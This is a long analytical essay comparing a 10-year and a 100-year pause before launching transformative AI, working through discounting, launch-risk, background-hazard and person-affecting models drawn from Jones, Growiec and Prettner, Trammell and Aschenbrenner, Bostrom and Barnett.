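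The best waiting time can vary widely with δ + h and s. Suppose launch risk starts at 90%. If δ + h is 3% and s is 10%, the planner should launch after about 14 years, when the risk has fallen to 23%. A 10-year delay has an expected value of 50% of K, and a 100-year delay 5%. If δ + h is 0.1% and s is 1%, the planner should wait about 230 years, until the risk is 9%. The 10-year delay has an expected value of 18% of K, and the 100-year delay 61%.

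The next table gives the highest δ + h at which the 100-year delay is better than the 10-year delay, for three levels of launch risk today.

| Safety progress (s) | Risk of 90% today | Risk of 50% today | Risk of 10% today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.59% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.42% | 0.44% | 0.06% |
| 3% | 1.17% | 0.49% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 0.45% | 0.23% | 0.04% |
| 30% | 0.05% | 0.03% | 0.01% |

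The 100-year delay does best when safety improves at a moderate pace. When s is 30%, nearly all the improvement arrives within the first decade, so the other 90 years add little. When s is 0.1%, launch risk is almost as high after a century as at the start.

The stopping rule can fail if progress is uneven. Suppose launch risk stays at 50% for 30 years and then a breakthrough cuts it to 5%. At the start s is zero, so the rule implies an immediate launch, but waiting for the breakthrough is better if δ + h is below 2.1%.

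The rule also shows why rivals might launch too early. A government that sees a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would use that figure for h, even if the hazard to humanity is only 0.1%. With s at 10% and no discounting, that government would launch at a risk of 9%, while the best threshold for humanity is 1%. In the 2021 model, publishing a safety technique could therefore increase the total danger if it lowered launch risk from, say, 12% to 8%, because the government would then launch instead of waiting.

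### A better explosion after a longer wait

Even if waiting does nothing for safety, the longer delay could still be better if it led to a more valuable explosion. The later explosion would have to be more than e^(90δ) times as valuable as the earlier one, with each measured relative to the economy it starts from. That factor is about 2.5 at a δ of 1%, 15 at 3% and 90 at 5%, and background hazard raises it further.

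At a δ of 2%, the later explosion would have to be six times as valuable as the earlier one to justify the longer delay. Faster growth alone is unlikely to make that much difference. In the earlier example with the same δ and a σ of 1.5, even infinite consumption was worth only about a fifth more than 20% growth.

A fairer distribution could matter more. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, point out that even an AI designed to serve human welfare could leave many people badly off, for example by maximising average welfare when people care more about the worst-off. An explosion that benefited everyone could be worth ten times as much as one that gave the same benefit to a tenth of the population. That would be enough to justify the longer delay at a δ of 2%, though not at 3%, and only if people couldn't fix the unequal distribution after an early explosion. Otherwise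 they could have both the early start and the fairer outcome.

If the longer delay doubles the value of the explosion as well as cutting its launch risk from 50% to 1%, the limit on δ + h rises from 0.76% to 1.5%.

### How much risk is worth taking

A planner needs to know how much extra wealth could compensate for a chance of extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones uses what Americans will pay to reduce their own risk of death to value a year of life at about $250,000. Annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

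In Jones's first model, society decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption (10% divided by 1%). A year of life is initially worth six years of consumption, and its value rises as people get richer.

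The best stopping point depends heavily on curvature (σ). When σ is 1, society runs the AI for 40 years, which makes everyone 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. When σ is 2, it stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, running the AI is worthwhile only while a year of life is worth less than five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society never turns the AI on, whether σ is 1, 2 or 3.

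In Jones's second model, a single launch either kills everyone immediately or permanently raises growth from 2% to 10%. When σ is 2, the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 4.9%. If a successful launch instead brings infinite consumption at once, the limit rises only to 7.1%.

The limit rises so little because a σ of 2 caps welfare. If today's consumption is 1 and a year of life is worth six times that, a year at consumption c provides 7 − 1/c units of welfare, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Infinite wealth would therefore raise the welfare from each year of life by a sixth, while extinction would eliminate all of that welfare. If ordinary growth were zero, the planner would accept a risk of at most one in seven. Growth of 2% halves that limit in Jones's model, because people would get much of the gain without AI.

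When σ is 1, welfare has no ceiling. A 55-fold rise in consumption lifts it from 6 to 10, and another 55-fold rise would lift it to 14. If infinite consumption were possible, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing.

Unlike extra wealth, longer lives do not lose value as people get richer. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk at a σ of 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Putting more weight on the future lowers the acceptable risk when AI brings only wealth, because extinction destroys more, but raises it when AI extends lives. In one of Jones's cases with very little discounting, infinite consumption and a halving of the death rate would justify a launch risk of 91%.

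Jones mentions that waiting until the risk can fall no further may be best, but does not model the wait. The last two columns below add the two delays to the second model. They show how high the launch risk after 10 years would have to be for a completely safe launch after 100 years to be better.

| Curvature (σ) | Highest acceptable risk today | Same, if AI halves the death rate | Risk after 10 years that justifies waiting 100 | Same, if AI halves the death rate |
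|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 29% | 47% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 3.9% | 24% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 1.3% | 22% |

Jones's values imply a δ of 4% when σ is 2. At that rate, the first planner, who cares only about the explosion, would choose the longer delay only if launch risk after 10 years exceeded 97%. A planner who also values ordinary life would choose it at a risk of just 3.9%, because the high δ makes the gain from an early explosion small, while a catastrophe would still destroy the much larger value of ordinary life.

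A high delay rate can therefore favour either the shorter or the longer delay, depending on why it is high. If δ is high because of impatience, people care less about the distant future, which strengthens the case for an early launch. The case for caution is stronger if δ is high because of strong curvature, since extra wealth then matters little.

People also become less willing to accept risk during the wait. After 100 years of 2% growth, they are about seven times richer, and the highest acceptable risk at a σ of 2 has fallen from 4.9% to 0.65%. If safety research had reduced launch risk only to 1% by then, it would be best not to launch.

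### How long a pause is worthwhile

An online extension of Jones's model adds ordinary growth of 2% whenever the AI is off. This alone shortens the best period of AI use from 37 to 15 years when σ is 1.01, AI growth is 10% and the yearly risk is 1%. The extension also lets society wait before turning the AI on, so that safety research can reduce the yearly risk.

The first test in the extension is a six-month pause that reduces catastrophe risk by a twentieth or a tenth, assuming AI growth of 30% and a yearly risk of 1%. The pause raises welfare only when σ is close to 1 and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by a tenth. The largest improvement is about 3%. In the other cases, the pause lowers welfare slightly because it postpones growth without making the AI much safer.

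When society can choose any length of pause and the risk falls by 10% a year, the original results include pauses of 5 and 13 years at low curvature and no pause at higher curvature. The author later found that the code had missed some of the best solutions, and the corrected code produced pauses in more cases.

Recalculating the model with a σ of 2 gives a best pause of about 14 years at a time preference of 2%, and between five and six years at 4%. At 2%, turning the AI on immediately is worth 3.9 years of today's consumption more than never using it. A 10-year pause is worth 6.8 years, a 14-year pause 7.0, and a 100-year pause only 0.4. A 100-year pause almost eliminates the risk, but a 10-year pause cuts it by nearly two thirds, and society can limit the remaining danger by turning the AI off after about five years.

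This last option explains much of the difference from the table above, where a single launch puts everyone at risk and can't be undone. The case for waiting a century is much stronger if people have only one chance to get the launch right.

### Why some limits are far stricter

Growiec and Prettner accept much less risk than Jones. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75% with AI-driven growth of 5% to 40%, and ask how much extinction risk a planner should accept for the faster growth. In their preferred case, with growth of 30%, a discount rate of 3% and a σ of 1.5, the planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away.

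The paper also considers an AI that starts out well aligned (its goals match human interests) but cannot correct its goals when circumstances change. If this flaw would cause extinction after 50 years, the planner would accept at most a 1.2% chance of it. Waiting might help less with this risk, because an AI that passed every test before launch could still fail decades later.

These limits are strict partly because of how Growiec and Prettner value life. They set welfare to zero at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption when σ is 1.5, and about 47,000 years when σ is 2. Jones's figure is six years of consumption, based on choices people actually make about risk.

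The next table repeats the calculation with their growth and discount rates but Jones's value of life.

| Curvature (σ) | Acceptable risk in Growiec and Prettner | With Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

The difference also affects the choice between delays. With a σ of 1.5 and their value of life, a safe launch after 100 years is better than a launch after 10 years if the earlier launch has a risk of catastrophe above 0.25%. With Jones's value of life, the threshold is 14%.

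Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that the world spends too little on AI safety is more robust than their limits on risk. Even when σ is 1, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. With Jones's value of life, the figure is still about 80%. The world spends close to 0% of its output on AI safety, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure.

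### The risks of standing still

A pause can also increase the total risk of catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes state risk, which comes from living with dangerous technologies that already exist, from transition risk, which comes from introducing new ones. In these terms, background hazard is a state risk and launch risk is a transition risk.

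State risk builds up with time. If the world must pass through a dangerous period that lasts 500 years, with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, the total chance of catastrophe is 39%. Moving through the same stages twice as fast cuts this to 22%. If technology stops advancing for good and the yearly risk never falls, catastrophe is eventually certain. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years.

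Transition risk depends on how many dangerous steps people take. Ten new technologies that each carry a 1% risk bring a total risk of just under 10%, whether they arrive over ten years or a hundred. Stopping before the first one avoids all of it. Speed changes the total only if introducing several technologies together changes the danger from each. Going slower is safer if introducing two at once is more than twice as dangerous per year as introducing one, and riskier if it is less than twice as dangerous.

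Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that growth makes societies more willing to pay for safety. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so the yearly hazard may rise at first and then fall. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner in which faster growth raises the yearly hazard but shortens the dangerous period. The philosopher David Thorstad found this argument unconvincing, according to an online *Summary* of his paper.

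In the main simulation, σ is 1.5, the present hazard is about 0.1% a year, and civilisation has a 65% chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points. By the same logic, freezing all technology at today's hazard for 10 years would lower the chance by about 0.6 points, and freezing it for 100 years would lower it by about 6 points.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's revised *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business readers, treats the paper as a case against pausing AI, on the grounds that waiting prolongs exposure to existing dangers. But the paper's strongest results are about speeding up or slowing down all technology together, and vaccines, disease monitoring and diplomacy could still improve during a pause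 on AI. The paper also gives an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and speeding up only the dangerous technologies makes catastrophe certain.

Whether an AI pause reduces total risk depends on how fast launch risk falls. If a successful launch would end the background hazard, waiting another year makes long-run survival more likely only if sp/(1 − p) is greater than h, where p is the current launch risk, s is the fraction by which it falls each year, and h is the annual background hazard. With a background hazard of 0.1%, launch risk must fall by more than 0.1% of its current level per year if it is now 50%, by more than 0.9% if it is 10%, and by more than 9.9% if it is 1%. The argument against waiting is therefore weak while AI is very dangerous and becomes strong as it gets safer.

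For example, suppose launch risk is 10% after 10 years. The background hazard during the wait raises the total risk to 10.9%. Over 100 years, the background hazard alone adds up to a 9.5% risk before launch, so the longer delay is safer only if launch risk has fallen below 1.5% by then.

AI might not end the background hazard, though. Growiec and Prettner note that it could design vaccines and help enforce nuclear disarmament, but could also design pathogens or make nuclear escalation more likely. To the extent that the hazard would be the same with or without AI, someone who cares only about long-run survival has no reason to launch early because of it. The hazard still reduces the expected value of a later growth explosion, because civilisation may end before it happens.

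### Evidence on background hazard and safety progress

Natural disasters are the smallest part of the background hazard, but the best evidence is about them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the chance of human extinction from natural events is below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on past natural catastrophes and the survival of other mammal species. Over a century, that limit comes to about 0.01%.

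Human-made hazards are probably much larger, but the figures for them are judgements. The 0.1% a year in the simulation matches Stern's allowance for extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, with about 10 percentage points of that from AI. The other risks together come to roughly 0.07% a year.

Part of Ord's remaining risk comes from technologies that don't exist yet, so a general halt to progress might lower it. In the online discussion of Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one participant removed AI and unforeseen dangers from Ord's estimates, reduced the risk from engineered pandemics, and arrived at 0.3% to 4% a century. A second participant thought most of today's risk comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear weapons, so a halt might lower it only from 1% to 0.8% a century. Pausing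 only AI while other technologies advanced might not lower the risk at all.

At any of these values, background hazard is small compared with a δ of 1% to 3%, so it strongly affects the choice between the delays only when δ is close to zero.

Estimates of launch risk differ far more. Growiec and Prettner list experts' probabilities of an AI catastrophe, ranging from about zero for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development. In March 2026, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with about three percentage points of that from AI. Many of these figures differ from launch risk because they include the chance that very advanced AI never arrives. For example, if it has a 50% chance of arriving and a 10% overall chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk given that it arrives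 is 20%.

Nobody has measured safety progress, so the rate of 10% a year in both the 2021 model and the extension of Jones's model is an assumption. The earlier examples require smaller annual declines in launch risk between years 10 and 100: 4.3% a year to go from 50% to 1%, and 2.4% a year to go from 90% to 10%. But these declines have to continue for 90 years, and there is no record of anything comparable.

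The available data measure effort on AI safety, which is weak evidence of how quickly the risk is falling. Growiec and Prettner cite estimates that about $50 million went to reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020, that some 400 people worked on AI alignment in 2022, and that 1% to 3% of AI publications are about safety. Such a small field might grow quickly during a pause and make faster progress. It might also shrink if the danger seemed less urgent, or its researchers might struggle to learn about advanced systems that nobody was allowed to build.

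A participant in the discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft made the related point that how much work people put into safety matters more than how many years they have. Another cited an argument by the writer Wei Dai that safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI and receives less effort, so slower progress gives safety research time to catch up. Both could be right, since extra time helps only if people use it for safety research.

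Some launch risk may remain however long people wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research can remove only half of it, with that half shrinking by 10% a year. The total risk is then 34% after 10 years and 25% after 100. For the planner who cares mainly about the explosion, the longer delay is better only if δ + h is below 0.15%, compared with 0.23% if research could eventually remove all the risk.

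## Counting only people alive today

So far, the comparison has included benefits both to people alive today and to people born later. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist now, or will exist regardless, count. Almost everyone alive today will die before a 100-year delay ends, so almost everyone who would enjoy the growth has yet to be born. People who hold this view therefore see little value in growth that arrives so late.

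About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. At that rate, about 620 million people die during a 10-year delay, close to 8% of the world's eight billion. Nearly all eight billion die during a 100-year delay. By this measure the longer delay is about 13 times as bad, although only ten times as long, because today's population ages and its death rate rises. These deaths count against a delay only if AI would have prevented them.

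### Bostrom's timing model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks which launch date would give people alive today the most years of life. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person, and launching it corresponds to starting the growth explosion. The benefit in this model is longer life rather than higher consumption.

Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, since life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives an average of 1,400 more years. If the only choice is to launch now or never, and p is the launch risk, launching adds to expected life whenever (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40. This allows a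 launch risk as high as 97%.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart condition who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient might do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but could die first. To include the wait, let m be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and n the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). Launch risk starts at p₀ and falls by a proportion s each year, so after T years it is p = p₀(1 − s)^T. If the launch goes wrong, everyone dies. In discounted years of life, a delay of T years then gives the average person

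(1 − e^(−(m + ρ)T))/(m + ρ) + e^(−(m + ρ)T) × (1 − p) × q/(n + ρ).

The first term is the value of life before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the value of the life that follows, all discounted at ρ. The factor q is how many times as good a year of life is after the launch as before it.

When q is 1, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to roughly (m − n)/(m + ρ + s). Greater impatience, meaning a higher ρ, lowers this threshold and so lengthens the wait. It shortened the wait for the planner who cared only about the explosion, but people in Bostrom's model also care about the ordinary lives they already have, which a failed launch would end.

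The table gives a selection of Bostrom's results for the best delay, in years.

| Launch risk today | Yearly fall (s) | No discounting | ρ = 3% | ρ = 3%, later life twice as good | ρ = 3%, ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1% | 0 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 | 11 | 6.7 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 1% | 14 | 76 | 27 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 1% | 36 | 97 | 48 | 21 |
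| 99% | 10% | 16 | 18 | 13 | 11 |
| 99% | 50% | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Most of these delays are much closer to 10 years than to 100. A long wait is best only when the launch is very dangerous and safety improves slowly. (The paper also gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year without discounting. This looks like a misprint, because the formula gives 31.)

The best delay for an individual can differ greatly from the average. If launch risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay without discounting is about four months for someone who expects to live another 10 years, and about 13 years for someone who expects another 60. Bostrom adds that poor or ill people have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore favours an earlier launch.

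### When discounting favours the longer delay

The formula applies to delays of both 10 and 100 years, though Bostrom doesn't compare the two directly. If launch risk is 99% today and falls each year by 1% of its previous level, it is 90% after 10 years and 36% after 100.

Without discounting, the 10-year delay gives the average person 123 expected years of life, 9 before the launch and 114 after it. The 100-year delay gives 110, with 37 before the launch and 73 after it. The later launch is six times as likely to succeed, but only 8% of people alive today live to see it, compared with 78% for the earlier launch. The best delay is 36 years, which gives about 200 expected years.

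Discounting reverses the ranking of the two delays. The last column of the next table shows how many times as good life must be after the launch as before it for the 10-year delay to be the better option.

| Time preference (ρ) | 10-year delay | 100-year delay | No launch | Quality needed (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 123 | 110 | 40 | 0.7 |
| 0.5% | 22.2 | 37.2 | 33.3 | 2.9 |
| 1% | 15.3 | 29.5 | 28.6 | 3.8 |
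| 3% | 9.7 | 18.2 | 18.2 | 5.5 |

The reversal happens because discounting shrinks a very long future much more than a short one. Without discounting, a successful launch gives people 1,400 years instead of 40, 35 times as many, so even a 10% chance of success is worth taking. At a 3% discount rate, the 1,400 years are worth 33 and the 40 years are worth 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice as much as ordinary life, which is not nearly enough to justify a 90% chance of immediate death. The highest launch risk worth accepting, compared with never launching, falls from 97% to 44%.

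The order reverses once the rate of time preference (ρ) reaches about 0.04%, less than a tenth of the 0.5% the British government uses.

Discounting alone still can't make a later explosion better than an earlier one. A later one can be better here because an early launch usually kills everyone. If the launch were completely safe, the average person would lose 301 of the 1,400 years to the 10-year delay and 1,248 to the 100-year delay, about four times as many.

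At a 3% discount rate, the 100-year delay wins mainly because it is almost the same as never launching. After discounting, it is worth only about four days more than no launch. Some of Bostrom's longest delays should be read the same way. With a 99% risk that falls by 0.1% a year, the best delay at 3% is 825 years, which for people alive today means they should not launch.

If life after the launch is good enough, the 10-year delay is again better, because impatient people dislike waiting for that life. At a 3% discount rate, life after the launch must be about 5.5 times as good as life now. Wealth alone is unlikely to achieve this. With Jones's value of life and a σ of 2, unlimited wealth makes a year of life only a sixth better. Even with a σ of 1, consumption would have to rise by a factor of more than 500 billion to make life 5.5 times as good. The improvement would have to come mostly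 from things money can't buy today, such as an end to chronic pain or to the decline of old age.

The 100-year delay loses its advantage when the risk is lower and falls faster. If launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, it is 17% after 10 years and close to zero after 100. At a ρ of 3%, the 10-year delay gives 23.2 discounted years and the 100-year delay gives 18.2. The extra 90 years remove nearly all of the remaining 17% risk, but very few people alive today would live long enough to benefit.

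The timing of safety progress matters as well as its average speed. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers can study a finished system instead of its weaker predecessors. In one scenario, risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for five years, and 2% from then on. If the system already exists and its launch risk starts at 99%, the risk falls to 37% after 10 years and 6% after 100. The 10-year delay is then slightly better even at a 3% discount rate, giving 19.5 discounted years compared with 18.2 for the 100-year delay.

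Bostrom concludes that developers should move quickly until they have such a system, then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. A pause of the same length is less valuable if it comes before researchers can study that system. But these numbers are assumptions, and nobody knows whether access to a finished superintelligence would make it easier to control.

### How many people survive a century

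The model assumes a constant death rate, whereas real death rates start low and rise steeply with age. At the model's rate, 22% of today's people die within ten years, nearly three times the share suggested by 170,000 deaths a day. After a century, 8% are still alive, which would mean about 650 million people aged 100 or more. The model therefore overstates the harm of a 10-year delay and understates the harm of a 100-year delay.

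A simple correction is to spread the deaths of people alive today evenly over the next 80 years. Their average remaining life is still 40 years, but none of them reaches the end of a 100-year delay. With a 99% risk that falls by 1% a year and no discounting, the 10-year delay now gives 138 expected years and the 100-year delay only 40. The two delays nearly tied in the original calculation because it assumed that some people alive today would survive another 100 years, when almost none would.

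Discounting still reverses the order, but now at a ρ of about 0.25% instead of 0.04%. At 3%, the 100-year delay gives 20.7 discounted years and the 10-year delay gives 10.3, and life after the launch must be 5.7 times as good to change the order. Someone with no time preference has a clear reason to choose the 10-year delay, while someone with a ρ of 0.5% or more would choose the 100-year delay unless they expect life after the launch to be much better.

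### Barnett's two trade-offs

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without a formal model. He considers a one-year delay clearly worthwhile if it lowers extinction risk by ten percentage points. He rejects a ten-year delay that lowers it by one point, because faster medical progress might save nearly a billion people who would die under that delay.

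The estimate of nearly a billion is too high. Ten years at 170,000 deaths a day add up to about 620 million, and a billion would require an average of 274,000 a day. The number of deaths may rise as the world's population ages, but probably not by 60% within the decade. Better medicine also couldn't prevent every death from accidents and wars.

Barnett's judgements don't depend on the exact figure. A ten-point reduction in extinction risk saves 800 million of today's eight billion people on average, about 13 times the 62 million who die during a one-year delay. A one-point reduction saves 80 million, about an eighth of the 620 million who die during a ten-year delay. By this count, each year of delay has to lower the risk by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many people as die.

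Counting deaths this way assumes that someone who dies during the delay loses as much as someone AI kills. This is roughly true if AI would have given both another 1,400 years. If AI brings only modest medical progress, a person who dies at 85 during the delay loses perhaps a few years, while the average person would lose decades to extinction. A much smaller reduction in risk would then justify the delay.

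A 100-year delay can't pass Barnett's test at any plausible level of risk. It would have to lower the risk by 0.8 percentage points a year for a century, or about 80 points in all. People alive today would also die before the improvement was complete, so they could gain only the chance to live out their ordinary lives. Without discounting, waiting is worthwhile for them only if an immediate launch would be about 97% likely to kill them, as in Bostrom's simplest case.

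Barnett also doubts that delay would make AI much safer. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. If so, Bostrom's s would be close to zero during a pause that stopped people using new systems. The argument is convincing for faults that harm a few people at a time, but nobody can learn from an accident that kills everyone. A commenter on Barnett's essay added that learning from use is harder when a technology changes quickly, which is a reason to slow down even if Barnett is right that safety comes from use.

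### Would longer lives arrive quickly?

Bostrom's formula assumes that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. Guthmann, replying to Barnett, thought AI would not greatly change the drugs people use until the early 2040s, even if sufficiently capable AI arrived in 2030. Approval alone takes at least about seven years, and researchers worked for half a century on the hormone that led to today's weight-loss drugs. Guthmann also pointed out that many people already know what would make them healthier, such as giving up smoking, but don't do it.

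With a 99% risk that falls by 1% a year and no discounting, a 12-year lag between the launch and longer lives reduces expected years of life from 123 to 94 for the 10-year delay, and from 110 to 92 for the 100-year delay. If the lag is longer than about 16 years, the 100-year delay gives more expected years. If deaths are spread over 80 years, the 10-year delay still gives more after a 12-year lag, with 117 years compared with 40.

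Deaths during a delay still count when there is a lag. If cures arrive in 2052 instead of 2042, the people at risk are those who die between those years. About as many people will die in that decade as in the coming decade, but more of them will be people not yet born today, so a strictly person-affecting count is somewhat lower.

The size of the medical gain matters more than its timing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average remaining life, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch would fall from 97% to 33%. With a starting risk of 99% that falls by 1% a year, the 100-year delay would then give 40 expected years and the 10-year delay only 14. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the 10-year delay would still give more, at 47 years compared with 42. The case for accepting an extreme risk therefore depends on a cure for ageing, and no evidence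 yet shows how long people would live with one.

### Medicine without superintelligence

The case for an early launch is weaker if people can live much longer without superintelligence. Suppose ordinary medical progress halves the death rate, so that people have 80 years left on average. In Bostrom's formula, 29% of them would live through a 100-year delay. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, with no discounting, the 100-year delay gives 313 expected years and the 10-year delay 139. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the 10-year delay still gives more expected years, 1,030 compared with 458.

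Bostrom tests a more extreme case, in which the death rate falls to its post-launch level before anyone launches superintelligence. For an existing system that starts with a 99% risk, the best pause rises from about 6 years to 26 at a ρ of 3%, and to 43 at 1.5%. The death rate wouldn't have to fall immediately. If people became confident that treatments available within five years would slow ageing by 90%, they could wait 50 years with less risk of dying than they now face in ten.

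Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more likely if superintelligence is still decades away, but the paper gives no probability for it. This omission is serious because the probability could determine which delay is better when launch risk is high. Bostrom expects AI just short of superintelligence to do little to lower death rates at first, since new treatments need clinical trials and take time to reach most of the world.

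One proposal is to slow general AI while speeding up specialised medical systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In the discussion under the essay, Barnett objected that new treatments depend on whole industries as well as on research. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which needed large plants to make liquid helium. Barnett expects general-purpose AI to help most because it can do many kinds of work, though the same ability makes it dangerous. If Barnett is right, a pause that exempts medical AI would save some of the lives at stake, but probably a minority. The MRI example also suggests that superintelligence would need time to build its own industries, which supports Guthmann's point about delays.

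### Is 1,400 years worth 35 times as much as 40?

Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. They value the years they already expect more than the same number of extra years. Bostrom allows for this by raising total years of life to a power below 1. Studies of how people value longer lives suggest a power of about 0.74. At that power, 1,400 years of life are worth 14 times as much as 40 years, rather than 35 times as much.

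This adjustment favours caution. Without discounting, and with a 99% risk that falls by 1% a year, the 10-year delay becomes equivalent to a guaranteed 70 years of life and the 100-year delay to a guaranteed 105. This ranking again depends on the model's unrealistic assumption about who survives. If deaths are spread over 80 years, the 10-year delay is better, by 77 years to 40.

Even with this adjustment, a person would accept a coin flip between death and a life about 2.6 times as long. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that people are nearly so willing to gamble. Haggstrom expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and would think it absurd to be asked. This is a guess rather than a survey result, and some people might refuse because they don't believe the offer. But the studies Bostrom relies on concern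 ordinary lifespans, so they are weak evidence about lives of a thousand years.

Some people think that a life is complete at about 70 and that further years add little. On that view the best delay is considerably longer, because the young could lose most of a normal life while the old have little to gain. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less attractive today because old age often brings illness and loneliness, which a successful launch might end. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. These patients clearly valued being alive, but they were choosing between months of life rather than centuries.

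### Caring about people not yet born

The model leaves out living people's concern for humanity's future. Bostrom considers concern for relatives but argues that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, who have more time to wait, while the grandchildren may want an earlier one for their grandparents. Haggstrom objects that this covers only people alive now. Someone who cares about future generations has a further reason to avoid extinction, and concern for older relatives does not offset it.

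In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom's formula rules out the slimmest chances, because launching is better than never launching only if it has at least a 3% chance of success. But a gamble with a 5% chance would still qualify, and people born later would probably not have wanted earlier generations to take it. Bostrom had already said in the discussion that the person-affecting view may be only one part of a more plausible mixture of views, and he did not endorse it all things considered.

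Barnett argued in the same discussion that most people show little concern for the distant future. Barnett's examples were that birth rates are falling, politics is mostly about the living, and people have usually chosen cheap fuel over protecting the climate. Barnett also cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked directly did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom likewise argued that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might be born in future millennia. The critic answered Bostrom that governments plan hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

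The critic is right about that difference, and even a modest concern for humanity's survival can change the result when the two delays are close in value. With a 99% risk that falls by 1% a year, humanity has a 10% chance of surviving the launch after a 10-year delay and a 64% chance after a 100-year delay, ignoring other catastrophes. Without discounting, someone who valued humanity's survival as much as 24 extra years of their own life would prefer the 100-year delay. If deaths are spread over 80 years, the figure is 183 years, still a small part of a 1,400-year life.

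If the extinction risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% with each year of delay, a 10-year delay already raises humanity's chance of survival to 83%. A person would prefer a 100-year delay to a 10-year one only if they valued humanity's survival at more than 4,000 years of their own life.

Haggstrom also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people, and criticises Bostrom for leaving consent out. Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that one can study the consequences of a decision without settling who should make it. There is a strong case for requiring consent from the public when a company might kill everyone. But if superintelligence could have saved the people alive today, a 100-year delay would also decide the fate of nearly all of them, so there is a case for asking them about the delay too.

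## Valuing the far future without discounting

When ρ is zero, people who live a million years from now count as much as people alive today. If the future is also long and good, a 100-year delay loses almost exactly ten times as much value as a 10-year delay, because each year of delay loses the same amount. But both delays lose only a tiny share of the future's total value, so the longer delay can be better if it lowers catastrophe risk even very slightly.

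### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity forgoes while it lacks the technology to settle space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10^13 stars (a 1 followed by 13 zeros). If 10^10 people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at a time. With lifespans of about a century, a 100-year delay would forgo 10^23 lives and a 10-year delay would forgo 10^22, or more than ten trillion lives for each second of delay. If computers powered by the stars could run simulated people, the loss would be about 10^38 lives a century.

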